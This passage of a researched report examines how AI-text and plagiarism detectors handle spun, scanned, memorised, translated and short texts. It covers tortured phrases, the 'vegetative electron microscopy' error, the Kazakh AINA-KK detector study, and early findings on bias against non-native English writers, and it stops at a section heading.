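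Both could weaken with time. Cabanac expects that LLMs may one day produce tortured phrases themselves, as journals publish more papers that contain them. For now, other leftover phrases are much better evidence that someone used an LLM. Besançon lists "regenerate response" and "as of my last knowledge update", which authors copied from ChatGPT into published papers along with the text they wanted.

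### The Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described tortured phrases in 2021, and the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches for them, went online the same year. Contributors collect the phrases by hand, along with the standard term each one replaces. The screener searches for them in the full text of papers in Dimensions, a large database of scholarly publications, and a person then checks the papers it finds. The list had 558 phrases in the version Lay and colleagues used in 2022 and more than 8,000 by early 2026.

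The number of flagged papers has also grown. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports more than 18,000 articles with at least five different tortured phrases each. Publishers had retracted only about 2,900 of them, or 16%.

If one paper contains five different phrases from the list, that is strong evidence that somebody used a spinner, but it doesn't show which text was spun or who ran the tool. An investigator still has to find the original. In one retraction notice, IOP Publishing named the earlier publication and reported that nonsensical phrases throughout the retracted article were masking overlap with it. The authors agreed to the retraction. Sage now seems to treat the phrases as one sign among several. Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026) reports a notice of August 5, 2026 that retracted 34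 papers for reasons that included suspected third-party involvement, manipulated citations and tortured phrases.

The list produces some false hits. Besançon expected the screener to flag his own essay because it quotes many of the phrases, and he relied on the human check to clear it. A phrase on the list can also come from something other than a spinner, as "vegetative electron microscopy" does.

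Screening against a list of known phrases probably misses far more papers than it wrongly flags, because it can find only phrases that somebody has already noticed. Recognising that "ghostly grouping" stands for "spectral clustering" takes someone who knows statistics, so coverage depends on which specialists have contributed, and in 2025 there was still a gap in the humanities and social sciences. *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025) calls a fixed list brittle, since a tool that uses new synonyms gets past it. Copied text can also get past if it was disguised by a smoother method, such as having an LLM paraphrase it or translating it into German and back.

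### Software that recognises spun text

Some researchers have tried to detect spun text without the list. As Lay and colleagues recount, Wahle and colleagues assembled 193,646 paragraphs that two spinners, SpinBot and SpinnerChief, had reworded from research papers, Wikipedia articles and theses by students writing in a second language. They trained classifiers, some of them based on neural language models, to tell the reworded paragraphs from originals. Their results, published in 2022, showed that the classifiers could supplement text-matching programs such as Turnitin, which compare a submission with known sources and often miss a source once a spinner has changed the words.

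Recognising a tortured phrase that nobody has listed is harder. Lay and colleagues first trained a classifier on five-word snippets and got an accuracy of 98%, but the same phrases appeared in the training and test data, and they suspected that it had only learned particular words. They then tested a neural classifier on phrases that were not in its training data. It found just 3% of the snippets with tortured phrases, but its accuracy was still 88% because nearly all the snippets were normal and it labelled almost everything normal. With equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

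Martel and colleagues looked for tortured phrases with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. They hid the words of a sentence one at a time and had the model estimate how likely each hidden word was, given the words on both sides. If one word in a noun phrase was improbable enough, they marked the whole phrase. On a small set of spun sentences, this caught 87% of the tortured phrases, and 61% of the phrases it marked were tortured. It found "width and profundity" but missed "convoluted neural system", a mangled "convolutional neural network", and it wrongly marked "brain tumor". They conclude that specialists still have to check the results.

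### How an AI detector would score spun text

No published study seems to have tested current AI detectors on human text that has gone through a spinner. The method Martel and colleagues used finds spun phrases by their improbability, and a detector based on perplexity treats improbable wording as a sign of a human writer. This suggests that such a detector would label spun text as human.

The effect on Binoculars, the detector that compares two models, is easy to work out for a single word. Suppose that after "randomized controlled" both models give "trial" a probability of 90% and share the remaining 10% equally among 100 other words, one of which is "preliminary". The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, here with natural logarithms:

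| Next word | Probability | Surprise | Average surprise of the models' own guesses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trial | 90% | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| preliminary | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.79 | 8.8 |

Binoculars adds up the surprise over the whole text before it divides, and a low score means AI. A few words like "preliminary" therefore push a text firmly towards "human". In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, which introduced the detector, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found that random strings of word-pieces, the extreme case, scored about 1.35 on average. Human writing averages about 1, and only texts below 0.901 count as AI.

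Word-swapping seems to have had a similar effect in the 2023 test of fourteen detectors, which seldom gave a clearly correct verdict on hand-edited ChatGPT output. Trained classifiers are harder to predict. A classifier trained on spun LLM output labelled as AI might learn to treat odd synonyms as a sign of AI, and so repeat Sage's mistake.

A person who reads "attractive resonance" and suspects ChatGPT will often disagree with AI-detection software. If the paper was copied from a human source, the software is right to label the prose "human", but that label doesn't help an editor identify the plagiarism.

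### Copying word for word

A detector that uses only the words must give a copied passage the same score as the original, so its false positive rate (FPR) on copied text is the same as its FPR on the kind of text people copy from. That rate can be very low for student essays, as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found for both Pangram and GPTZero. Today, these detectors would almost certainly classify a copy of a pre-ChatGPT admissions essay as human-written.

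Text copied from more formal sources is more likely to be mistaken for AI writing, at least by detectors whose code is public. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that the strongest public detectors, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, wrongly flagged between 71% and 98% of formal human essays. The paper attributes this to the detectors measuring how typical the wording is, since polished professional prose is very typical. A student who copies from a well-edited textbook may therefore be accused of using AI instead of plagiarism. A text-matching program would do better because it can point to the source.

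Famous texts get flagged for a further reason, the one that applies to the Declaration of Independence: LLMs have memorised them. Hans and colleagues measured the effect on eleven well-known or likely memorised texts, of which Binoculars classified three as machine-written. These are six of the eleven, with both measures on a logarithmic scale:

| Text | Perplexity | Cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
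|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | AI |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | AI |
| Passage from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | AI |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
| An unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

Nearly every word in a memorised text is like "trial" in the earlier example. The models give one word almost all the probability, and that word comes next. Cross-perplexity also falls because the models' predictions are so concentrated, which partly protects famous texts from being classified as AI-written. This was just enough to keep "Blowin' in the Wind" on the human side, but not the Constitution.

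Memorisation probably doesn't explain why Binoculars flagged the *Cosmos* passage, because its perplexity is more than three times that of the Constitution and close to that of ordinary prose. The eleven texts are also hand-picked, and three flagged out of eleven is weak evidence of how often copied text in general gets flagged.

Newspapers reported in 2023 that detectors were labelling the US Constitution as AI-generated. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, write that later work fixed the problem, but only after it had damaged public trust. They think people would have been more forgiving if the detector's output had included the reason, which was that an AI could have memorised the text.

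Hans and colleagues partly defend the verdict. Binoculars estimates whether a similar language model could have produced the text, and a chatbot would recite the Constitution if asked. The researchers suggest that flagging memorised text may even be welcome in plagiarism checks. But someone using Binoculars to remove LLM output from a collection of historical documents would lose the Constitution too.

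## The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" and other scanning errors

Language models memorise mistakes as well as famous texts. One such mistake is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, which uses a beam of electrons to form an image of a sample's surface. By April 2025 the wrong term had appeared in 22 papers listed on Google Scholar, and it could have come from a bad scan, a mix-up between two Farsi words or an LLM.

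### A column break and a dot

In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* published two articles that mentioned both electron microscopy and vegetative bacteria, meaning bacteria that are growing rather than dormant. The journal printed its text in two columns. In one article, from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, explain that digitisation joined words across the columns, creating the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

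The term next appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a translation error, because the Farsi words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot. But Retraction Watch readers found that Google Translate distinguished the two words, so an author may have mistyped the Farsi word and the software translated it correctly. Only the Farsi draft could show whether the author or the translator made the mistake.

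Nothing suggests that the Iranian authors had seen the faulty scans. *Incident 1044* in the AI Incident Database describes the translation mistake as reinforcing the scanning error, but Snoswell and colleagues treat the two as unrelated errors that happened to produce the same words.

### The sleuths and the publishers

In November 2022, a Russian chemist using a pseudonym reported on PubPeer that the term appeared in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, published in Springer Nature's *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. The chemist told Alexander Magazinov, one of the researchers who first described tortured phrases. Magazinov found more examples through Google Scholar, most of them in papers by authors from Iran.

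Magazinov also found the 1959 article. Retraction Watch reported in early 2025 that he thought an AI model might have picked up the term from the faulty scan and repeated it in machine-generated text, which a network of fraudsters then plagiarised. Another sleuth, Nicholas Wise, matched the wastewater paper to a Farsi advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered authorship. The match is evidence of fraud, but it doesn't show what software, if any, the sellers used.

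Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases, among other concerns. MDPI instead corrected a different paper, changing "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" and "extracellular cells" to "extracellular membrane".

Elsevier at first defended the phrase when it appeared in a review of ways to extract and use cellulose (Saberi-Riseh, Gholizadeh Vazvani and colleagues, 2023, in *Agricultural wastes*). A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that the sample was cellulose made by bacteria, not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

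### What the completion test measured

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the term by giving each model snippets of the 1950s articles and looking at how it completed them. A model whose training data didn't include the faulty scan, or anything like it, should have continued with something sensible.

| Model | Developer | Completed the text with the false term |
|---|---|---|
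| BERT | Google | No |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | No |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | Anthropic | Yes |

In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained the term, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

This is good evidence that the error entered OpenAI's models between GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-3, released in 2020. The evidence for its source is weaker. Snoswell and colleagues compared the developers' disclosures about their training data and identified Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as the most likely source. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. But GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so the new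 data may not be the whole explanation. The comparison also doesn't show which pages in the archive carried the error. The scanned articles are the obvious candidates, especially since the prompts came from them, but the 2017 and 2019 papers were also online by then.

The test supports the first half of Magazinov's theory, that models had absorbed the term, though Freethink writes that it seemingly proved him right. Because it prompted models with old bacteriology, it doesn't measure the second half, that authors then got the term from a model. Someone who asks an LLM to describe a nanoparticle experiment gives it a very different context, in which "scanning" is by far the more common word before "electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues did not report how often a model inserts the false term when it drafts or translates a new paper, which is the rate that matters for accusing an author.

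### Telling the routes apart

The Problematic Paper Screener, the website that searches for tortured phrases, now searches for this term too. Snoswell and colleagues describe a match as a warning sign of possible AI-generated content, but the search would also find the 2017 paper, which is older than any model in their test. An investigator therefore needs other facts about a paper to determine where the term came from.

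| Fact to check | Bad scan | Farsi mix-up | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the paper | After the old articles were digitised | Any | 2020 or later |
| Authors' language | Any | Farsi | Any |
| Subject of the passage | Bacteria, as in the 1950s articles | Any use of a scanning electron microscope | Any use of a scanning electron microscope |
| Other oddities nearby | Broken words, sentences that switch subject | Other words that make sense as slips in Farsi | Leftover chatbot phrases |

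A modern paper is very unlikely to have picked up "vegetative electron microscopy" directly from the scan. Somebody would have had to copy from the scanned passage, and a paper on wastewater, for example, has no reason to contain sentences about bacterial cell walls. The scanning error matters mainly because AI models could learn the term from it.

Given the dates and the language, the Farsi mix-up is by far the best explanation for the 2017 and 2019 papers. A 2020 paper is less clear. Retraction Watch readers found the phrase in the abstract on the journal's web page but not in the PDF. Somebody probably prepared the two versions separately, which would fit a hurried translation for the website. GPT-3 existed in 2020, but few people had access to it.

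The date of the 2022 wastewater paper rules out only ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the same month as the chemist's report. The Farsi advertisement makes the mix-up more likely, since whoever produced the paper probably worked in Farsi. But they could also have copied the term from one of the earlier Iranian papers, a fourth route that leaves much the same traces. The term in the Elsevier journal's review may also have been copied from a source, since a review summarises other people's experiments. The review appeared online a year after ChatGPT, and two of its authors work in Iran, so neither the date nor the language rules out any of the routes.

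Knowing that a paper's authors used an LLM would not settle the matter either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Farsi-speaking authors publish 100,000 papers that mention scanning electron microscopy, drafting 80,000 with an LLM and translating 20,000 from Farsi. If the dot causes an error in one translated paper in 2,000, and an LLM produces the false term in one paper in 40,000, translation would account for ten cases and LLMs for two, although LLMs drafted most of the papers. If the LLM's rate were also one in 2,000, LLMs would account for 40 of the 50 cases. Nobody has measured either rate.

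Better evidence would come from the authors' files, such as a Farsi draft that has *robeshi* or *royashi* at the matching point, or a version history that shows when the English term was added. A second error can also help. "Extracellular cells", which MDPI corrected in the same paper, cannot result from the same dot, so something else also went wrong with that text, perhaps a poor translation, a text spinner or carelessness.

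Scanning errors can also corrupt the evidence used to date a text. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a search of its scanned Polish texts for dates after 1918, meant to remove modern documents that had been included by mistake. One nineteenth-century encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the OCR software had misread 1289. The paper puts 249 documents with several such dates on a separate review list, attributing the pattern to scanning.

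### How scanning noise should affect a detector

The false term "vegetative electron microscopy" has almost no influence on a detector's score. It is one improbable word in a paper of several thousand, and most detectors average over all the words or look for broad patterns. Widespread scanning damage does affect the score, because it changes the average.

Scanning errors should raise the perplexity that a detector measures. Suppose a clean passage has a perplexity of 8, or an average of 3 bits of surprise per word (log₂ 8 = 3). OCR software then misreads two words in every hundred, turning "bacterial" into "bactenal", for example. A language model assigns such a non-word a tiny probability. If each error adds 20 bits, the average rises to 3.4 bits and the perplexity to about 10.6.

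Merged columns do more harm. If a column is eight words wide and the software reads straight across the page, the text jumps to an unrelated sentence after every eighth word. Suppose each jump adds 10 bits of surprise to the next word. The average surprise then rises by 1.25 bits per word, to 4.25, and the perplexity more than doubles, to about 19, even though no word is misspelled.

As with spun text, both kinds of damage should make human writing look more human to a perplexity detector. The effect should be smaller with Binoculars, which divides perplexity by cross-perplexity, because garbled context also makes the models' predictions less certain and so raises cross-perplexity.

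Real scans contain enough errors for this to matter. In a hand-corrected sample from *Wieszcz-XIX*, 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible, and 45% of passages were too corrupt to correct. Two modern Polish language models, one of them far larger than the models trained on the collection, predicted the scanned texts less well than those models did. That fits the expected rise in perplexity, but old spelling and vocabulary must account for some of the difference.

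Column errors still happen. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen ways of extracting text from Spanish scholarship about the Visigoths. The test included multi-column pages because software that misjudges the columns interleaves them. The best tool got 97.7% of words right, while conventional OCR did much worse on scans and complicated layouts.

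### What the tests of detectors found

No published study seems to have scored the same human texts before and after scanning. The closest is a test of typed text with artificial errors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) altered human and LLM texts from two public collections in the same ways, because earlier tests had usually altered only the LLM text. They ran nine detectors with public code, including three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on half of the unaltered human texts, then measured the results on the other half.

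The detectors flagged between 0 and 1% of the human texts with added misspellings, irregular spacing or changed capitals. This matches the prediction that visible noise does not make human writing look like AI output. But scanning errors cluster on bad pages and include merged columns, stray headers and lost lines, which the experiment did not imitate. It also left out commercial detectors.

Invisible characters had the opposite effect. These codes take up no space on the screen and sometimes appear in text copied from web pages and PDFs. After Shill and Nandi inserted them into human texts from the first collection, Binoculars flagged 62% and a simple perplexity-type detector flagged 98%. This is probably because a character repeated at regular intervals is very easy to predict, which lowers the average surprise. When the researchers removed the characters, the simple detector's FPR went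 back to 1%. Someone who checks a scanned or copied document should therefore clean the text first and treat a score on the raw file with suspicion.

Scanned captions and fragments are often short, which is a separate problem. In the same experiment, RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, while Binoculars stayed stable at every length.

In the one small direct test of real scans, the blog experiment with old romance books, Pangram flagged almost nothing. The organiser used an AI-based OCR service, which produces much cleaner text than older software, so the result is weak evidence about noisy scans.

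AI tools that clean up scans also leave some of a model's own word choices in the text. Gómez Rey and colleagues tested LLMs on correcting OCR output and found no systematic improvement. The LLMs often made accurate text worse. An LLM could therefore partly reword a few sentences of a page that a person wrote in 1950 before it reaches a detector, and the person who scanned it might not know.

A scanning error does not prove that a text is human, either. Gómez Rey and colleagues describe an AI system that uses an LLM to answer questions from digitised documents. Asked which Visigothic king Witeric deposed, it replied "Liuva 11", because the OCR software had read the Roman numeral II as the number eleven.

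## Kazakh web pages from before ChatGPT

To measure a false positive rate (FPR), a tester needs texts that certainly came from people, such as those written before LLMs came into wide use. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Mansur Ozaman of Nazarbayev University in Astana collected such texts in Kazakh. The resulting collection, AINA-KK, has 3,811 human passages and 5,597 that are machine-written or of mixed origin.

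The best-known commercial detectors don't cover Kazakh, the state language of Kazakhstan. Turnitin's AI check handles seven other languages, and GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram do not list Kazakh as supported. Universities in Kazakhstan are still buying detectors. The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Kazakh Universities* (2026) reports a contract worth about $27,000 at Kazakh National Medical University, although the education ministry says such tools cannot be indisputable proof of misconduct. One vendor that Kazakh universities use advertises false positives "reduced to 1%".

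### What a date proves

AINA-KK's human passages come from four kinds of page. The encyclopedia passages come from a copy of Kazakh Wikipedia made on May 1, 2022. The news stories and the student reports and essays come from Common Crawl, which records when it captured each page. The latest of these captures was on November 29, 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release. The general web passages have no individual dates, but come from a collection built from 2018 crawls.

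These dates are strong evidence because they don't depend on the wording of the text. An outside archive recorded them, so nobody could have added ChatGPT output later. Some older web text did come from earlier models such as GPT-3, but Visokay and colleagues, who also use old web pages as human controls, treat the amount as negligible. In their sample, the commercial Pangram 4 flagged none of the old pages that the open Pangram model had flagged, which suggests that those pages were not early LLM output.

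Machine translation is a bigger problem because it has been free online since 1997. A page from 2018 predates ChatGPT but could still be Google Translate output. A date also doesn't show that the person named on the page wrote the text, and according to Ozaman, some of the student reports are compilations. LLMs may also have trained on old public pages, which can cause perplexity methods to misclassify those pages as machine-written, as happened with the US Constitution.

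### Five detectors trained on English

Ozaman first tested five popular detectors from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All five had been trained on English text. Each detector classified 1,530 of the human passages, plus machine-written passages from four LLMs, at its default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | LLM passages flagged |
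|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI RoBERTa | 11.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Fakespot RoBERTa | 25.5% | 33.3% | 35.2% |
| Desklib DeBERTa | 59.3% | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| TMR RoBERTa | 81.4% | 70.4% | 52.2% |

HC3 flagged almost no passages, so it avoided false accusations. TMR flagged human passages more often than LLM passages. If LLMs wrote 5% of the texts that a university checks, random flags would be right 5% of the time. Fakespot's flags would be right about 7% of the time and TMR's about 3%, so a flag from TMR would make it less likely that an LLM wrote the text.

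Raising the thresholds did not make these detectors work on Kazakh. Ozaman reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human Kazakh passages. None then caught more than 1.3% of the LLM passages, and four of the five flagged between 1.6% and 2.5% of the human test passages. A new threshold can't fix a detector that ranks passages poorly, and these detectors had AUROCs between 0.29 and 0.65 on Kazakh, where guessing gives 0.5.

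Using two of Google's Gemma 4 models, Binoculars detected 50.3% of the LLM passages at an FPR of 0.8%. With two Qwen3 models, it detected 1.3%. Gemma may have done better partly because it is related to Gemini, which wrote many of the test passages.

### Thresholds that nobody set on local writing

Ozaman also trained detectors on Kazakh. The main one is mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, fine-tuned to separate AINA-KK's human training passages from the output of four LLMs. It ranked the test passages almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), but at the default threshold of 0.5 it flagged 7.6% of the human ones as AI-written.

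To fix this, Ozaman set the threshold on 391 human passages about topics that were not in the training data. The FPR fell from 7.6% to 0.8%. The true positive rate (TPR) on the four LLMs in the training data fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.8%. It fell much more on two LLMs adapted to Kazakh that were not in the training data, from 85.9% to 47.1% on KazLLM and from 85.3% to 62.7% on Sherkala.

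With 391 passages, the threshold depends on the four or so that happen to score highest. Ozaman calculates that a threshold set this way for a 1% FPR usually has a true FPR between 0.4% and 2.6%. By chance, the 391 passages included no student writing.

### Short texts

When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, the Kazakh-trained detector flagged 24.4% of them at the default threshold, up from 7.6% at full length. Among the English-trained detectors, Fakespot's rate rose from 25.5% to 87.6%, while TMR's fell from 81.4% to 14.2%.

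The training data was part of the cause. The LLMs wrote less than Ozaman asked for, so 18.5% of the machine passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. A classifier trained on this mixture can learn to treat short texts as machine-written. Adding KazLLM and Sherkala to the training data made this worse, probably because most of Sherkala's passages are short. The new version caught more of the two models' text, but at the default threshold it wrongly flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts.

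Ozaman tried two ways to lower the FPR on excerpts. Cutting many of the human training passages to lengths typical of the LLMs' output lowered it from 26.9% to 13.2% at the default threshold. Setting separate thresholds for short texts, using human passages cut to the same length, lowered it to 1.5% without the length-matched training and 1.3% with it.

The two repairs lowered the rate, but they also reduced the share of machine excerpts the detector caught to 67.3%, from nearly all of them at the default threshold. Ozaman recommends that a detector report its error rate for texts of the same length as the one it is checking.

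### A second alphabet

Kazakhstan writes Kazakh in Cyrillic letters but is officially moving to a Latin alphabet. Ozaman converted test passages into the 2021 version of that alphabet without changing the words. The share of LLM text caught by the calibrated mDeBERTa detector fell from 98.8% to zero. Of the 20 detectors in this test, 17 caught at most 0.5% of the Latin-script LLM text. The other three caught more but also flagged 15% to 85% of the human text.

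The Latin "i" looks the same as the Kazakh "і" but has a different character code. Replacing a tenth of the eligible letters in machine text with Latin look-alikes cut the TPR from 99.0% to 63.3%. A detector can't simply treat Latin look-alikes as a sign of cheating, because 5.2% of AINA-KK's human passages contain them.

Converting everything back to Cyrillic before scoring restored the TPR to 99.0% in both cases, with an FPR of 0.4% on the converted human passages. But a program had produced the Latin text, and another program could reverse the conversion almost exactly. People who type Kazakh in Latin letters often spell informally, and Ozaman did not test text like that.

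### What the repairs cost

Ozaman applied the repairs to the mDeBERTa detector one after another. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | Text from the four training LLMs caught | KazLLM text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold of 0.5 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Threshold set on human Kazakh text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 47.1% |
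| Conversion to Cyrillic, training on both scripts | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 48.2% |
| Training on matched lengths | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 48.2% |
| Separate thresholds for short texts | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 45.9% |
| Binoculars added (final version) | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 57.6% |

The final version, AINA-KK-Det, flags a text if either the classifier or Binoculars does. This raises the TPR on KazLLM because the two methods miss different texts. But either method can also flag human text by mistake, so both thresholds must be stricter to keep the total false positive rate at 1%. The stricter thresholds lower the TPR on the training LLMs to 85.2%. On 50-word machine excerpts, the TPR drops to 41.1%.

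If LLMs wrote 5% of the texts, about 83% of this detector's flags would be correct. If its false positive rate were at the upper end of its uncertainty range, 62% would be.

These results probably overstate the detector's accuracy slightly. Ozaman developed the repairs using the same human test passages that produced the final figures, and compared several combinations on the test data before choosing one, so some of the chosen combination's lead may be luck. Ozaman considers the results on the separate development passages less biased. On those, the detector flagged 1.5% of human passages and caught 89.0% of the text from the training LLMs.

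### Polished and translated passages

AINA-KK has a separate class for passages of mixed origin. At its calibrated threshold, the mDeBERTa detector flagged 7.7% of the human passages that an LLM had polished and 7.9% of the passages that software had translated from Russian, compared with 0.8% of the ordinary human passages. XLM-R, another multilingual classifier, flagged 17.0% of the translations. mDeBERTa flagged 82.5% of the passages that open with about 50 human words and continue with LLM text.

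The Russian originals were web pages from before 2022, so people probably wrote most of them. Whether flagging the Kazakh version is a mistake depends on how one labels translated text, which Ozaman leaves to whoever makes the rules. But AINA-KK also labels some machine-translated passages human.

### Reading the "human" passages

Ozaman, a native Kazakh speaker, checked the collection by reading samples from it. In the first sample, 39 of 52 human passages were valid examples. Ozaman removed the others and wrote automatic filters for their defects, such as leftover website menus and lists of links. Once the collection was final, Ozaman read 52 new human passages, 13 of each kind.

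| Judgment | Passages |
|---|---|
| Valid | 33 |
| Broken or cut off | 12 |
| Reads like machine translation | 5 |
| Website boilerplate or partly Russian | 2 |

The share of valid passages was no higher after the filtering than before. Student writing, the kind of text that matters most to a university, had the lowest share, at 6 of 13.

An invalid passage may still be human-written. For example, a paragraph that stops in mid-sentence may be a student's own work that the web archive or the extraction software damaged. Only the five passages that read like translations raise doubts about who chose the words. Five out of 52 is about 10%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be from about 3% to 21%.

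The count also depends on one reader, Ozaman, who knew that each passage was supposed to be human. Claude Opus 5.5, an LLM given the same instructions, agreed with Ozaman on 79% of 100 passages. Such judgments vary even among native speakers. For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), people inspected web text in 23 languages and marked what looked unnatural, including very obvious machine translation. One of two Czech annotators marked 34% of the texts and the other marked 1%.

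A reader probably spots bad translations more easily than good ones. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* tested whether three LLMs could recognise machine translations in Swahili and Afrikaans. Without examples to learn from, they recognised between 14% and 46% of them, and lower-quality translations were easier to identify. A native speaker may do better than an LLM, but the count of five could still be too low. It could also be too high, since some people write stiffly without any software.

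### Why old Kazakh pages contain machine translation

Any collection of web text in a smaller language is likely to contain machine translation. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, grouped 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. Translated sentences existed in an average of 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

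The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were on average. Thompson and colleagues scored translation quality with software, and the average score fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. This suggests that most translations of sentences found in many languages were made by software. Because translations make up a large part of all the text in smaller languages, Thompson and colleagues conclude that much of the web in those languages is machine-translated.

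Thompson and colleagues looked up a sample of the most widely translated sentences, and most came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners. They think somebody wrote the articles in English and translated them in bulk to earn advertising money.

The web pages in that study date from December 2017 to February 2020, a period that includes the 2018 crawls behind AINA-KK's general web passages. The study infers machine translation from broad patterns and doesn't identify which individual pages were machine-translated. Kazakh may also differ from the average small language, for example by having more text translated from Russian.

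### What this does to the measured error rates

If some of the "human" passages are machine translations, the measured FPR is a mixture:

$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-m)\,h + m\,t$$

Here m is the share of machine-translated passages, h is the flag rate on text that people wrote in Kazakh, and t is the flag rate on translations.

Suppose m is 10%, as in Ozaman's sample, and t is 7.9%, the mDeBERTa detector's rate on the translations from Russian. The translations alone then contribute 0.79 percentage points, nearly all of the measured 0.8%, and the FPR on text originally written in Kazakh by people would be close to zero. This shows how a small share of translations can account for most of a low FPR. It is only an illustration, because old translations may score differently from the recent ones in the test.

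Contamination matters much less when the error rate is large. Even if TMR flagged all of those translations, its FPR on the other passages would still be about 79%. Ozaman also checked this directly. Of the 33 passages judged valid, TMR flagged 28 and Fakespot flagged 9, close to their rates on the whole collection.

Machine translations can also raise the threshold. If a tester allows only four of 391 passages to score above it, some of those four may be translations. The threshold is then higher than human writing requires, and the detector misses more LLM text.

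The broken passages may instead make the FPR look too low. The human passages are often damaged fragments of published pages, while the LLM passages are complete short compositions, so a classifier can partly tell them apart by form. A simple formula based on 23 surface features, such as punctuation and sentence length, reached an AUROC of 0.979. Digits also differ, appearing in 86% of the human test passages and only 28% of the LLM passages. The mDeBERTa detector flagged 2.4% of the human passages without digits and 0.6% of those with digits.

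A student's finished essay, with no damaged text or numbers, looks more like the LLM passages than a typical web fragment does, so the false positive rate on real coursework could be higher than AINA-KK indicates. Nobody knows whether this outweighs the effect of the translations.

### What remains untested in Kazakhstan

Ozaman worked alone and did not test any commercial detector, so the vendor's claim of a 1% false positive rate remains unchecked. The collection also has no text from ChatGPT's default model, though ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 94% of chatbot traffic in Kazakhstan.

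A university could test the claim on its own archive of coursework submitted before November 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tested GPTZero and Pangram this way on old application essays. If the false positive rate is 1%, a detector should flag about ten essays in a thousand. Essays submitted as files would avoid most of the damage found in web pages. But some students may have drafted in Russian and used Google Translate, and only their drafts could show this.

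## English essays by non-native writers, 2023 to 2026

Most detectors work best in English, but many people who write in English learned it as a second language. The idea that detectors are biased against these writers comes mainly from one experiment in spring 2023. Researchers have since repeated parts of it with newer detectors, much larger collections of essays and another language, and their results differ widely.

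### Seven detectors and 179 essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran two sets of essays through seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and Crossplag, using the versions online on March 15, 2023. The first set was 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. They came from a Chinese education website and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The second set was 88 essays by American eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14.

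On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three essays at most, so they were probably reacting to the same feature of the writing. A teacher who waited for all seven to agree would still have wrongly accused about one in five of the TOEFL writers.

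Besides having a different first language, the American writers were younger than the TOEFL writers and did a different task. The TOEFL essays all came from one website. According to the detector company Turnitin, they were all under 150 words long, and detectors are less reliable on short texts. Liang and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study with small samples.

### Why a small vocabulary can look like AI

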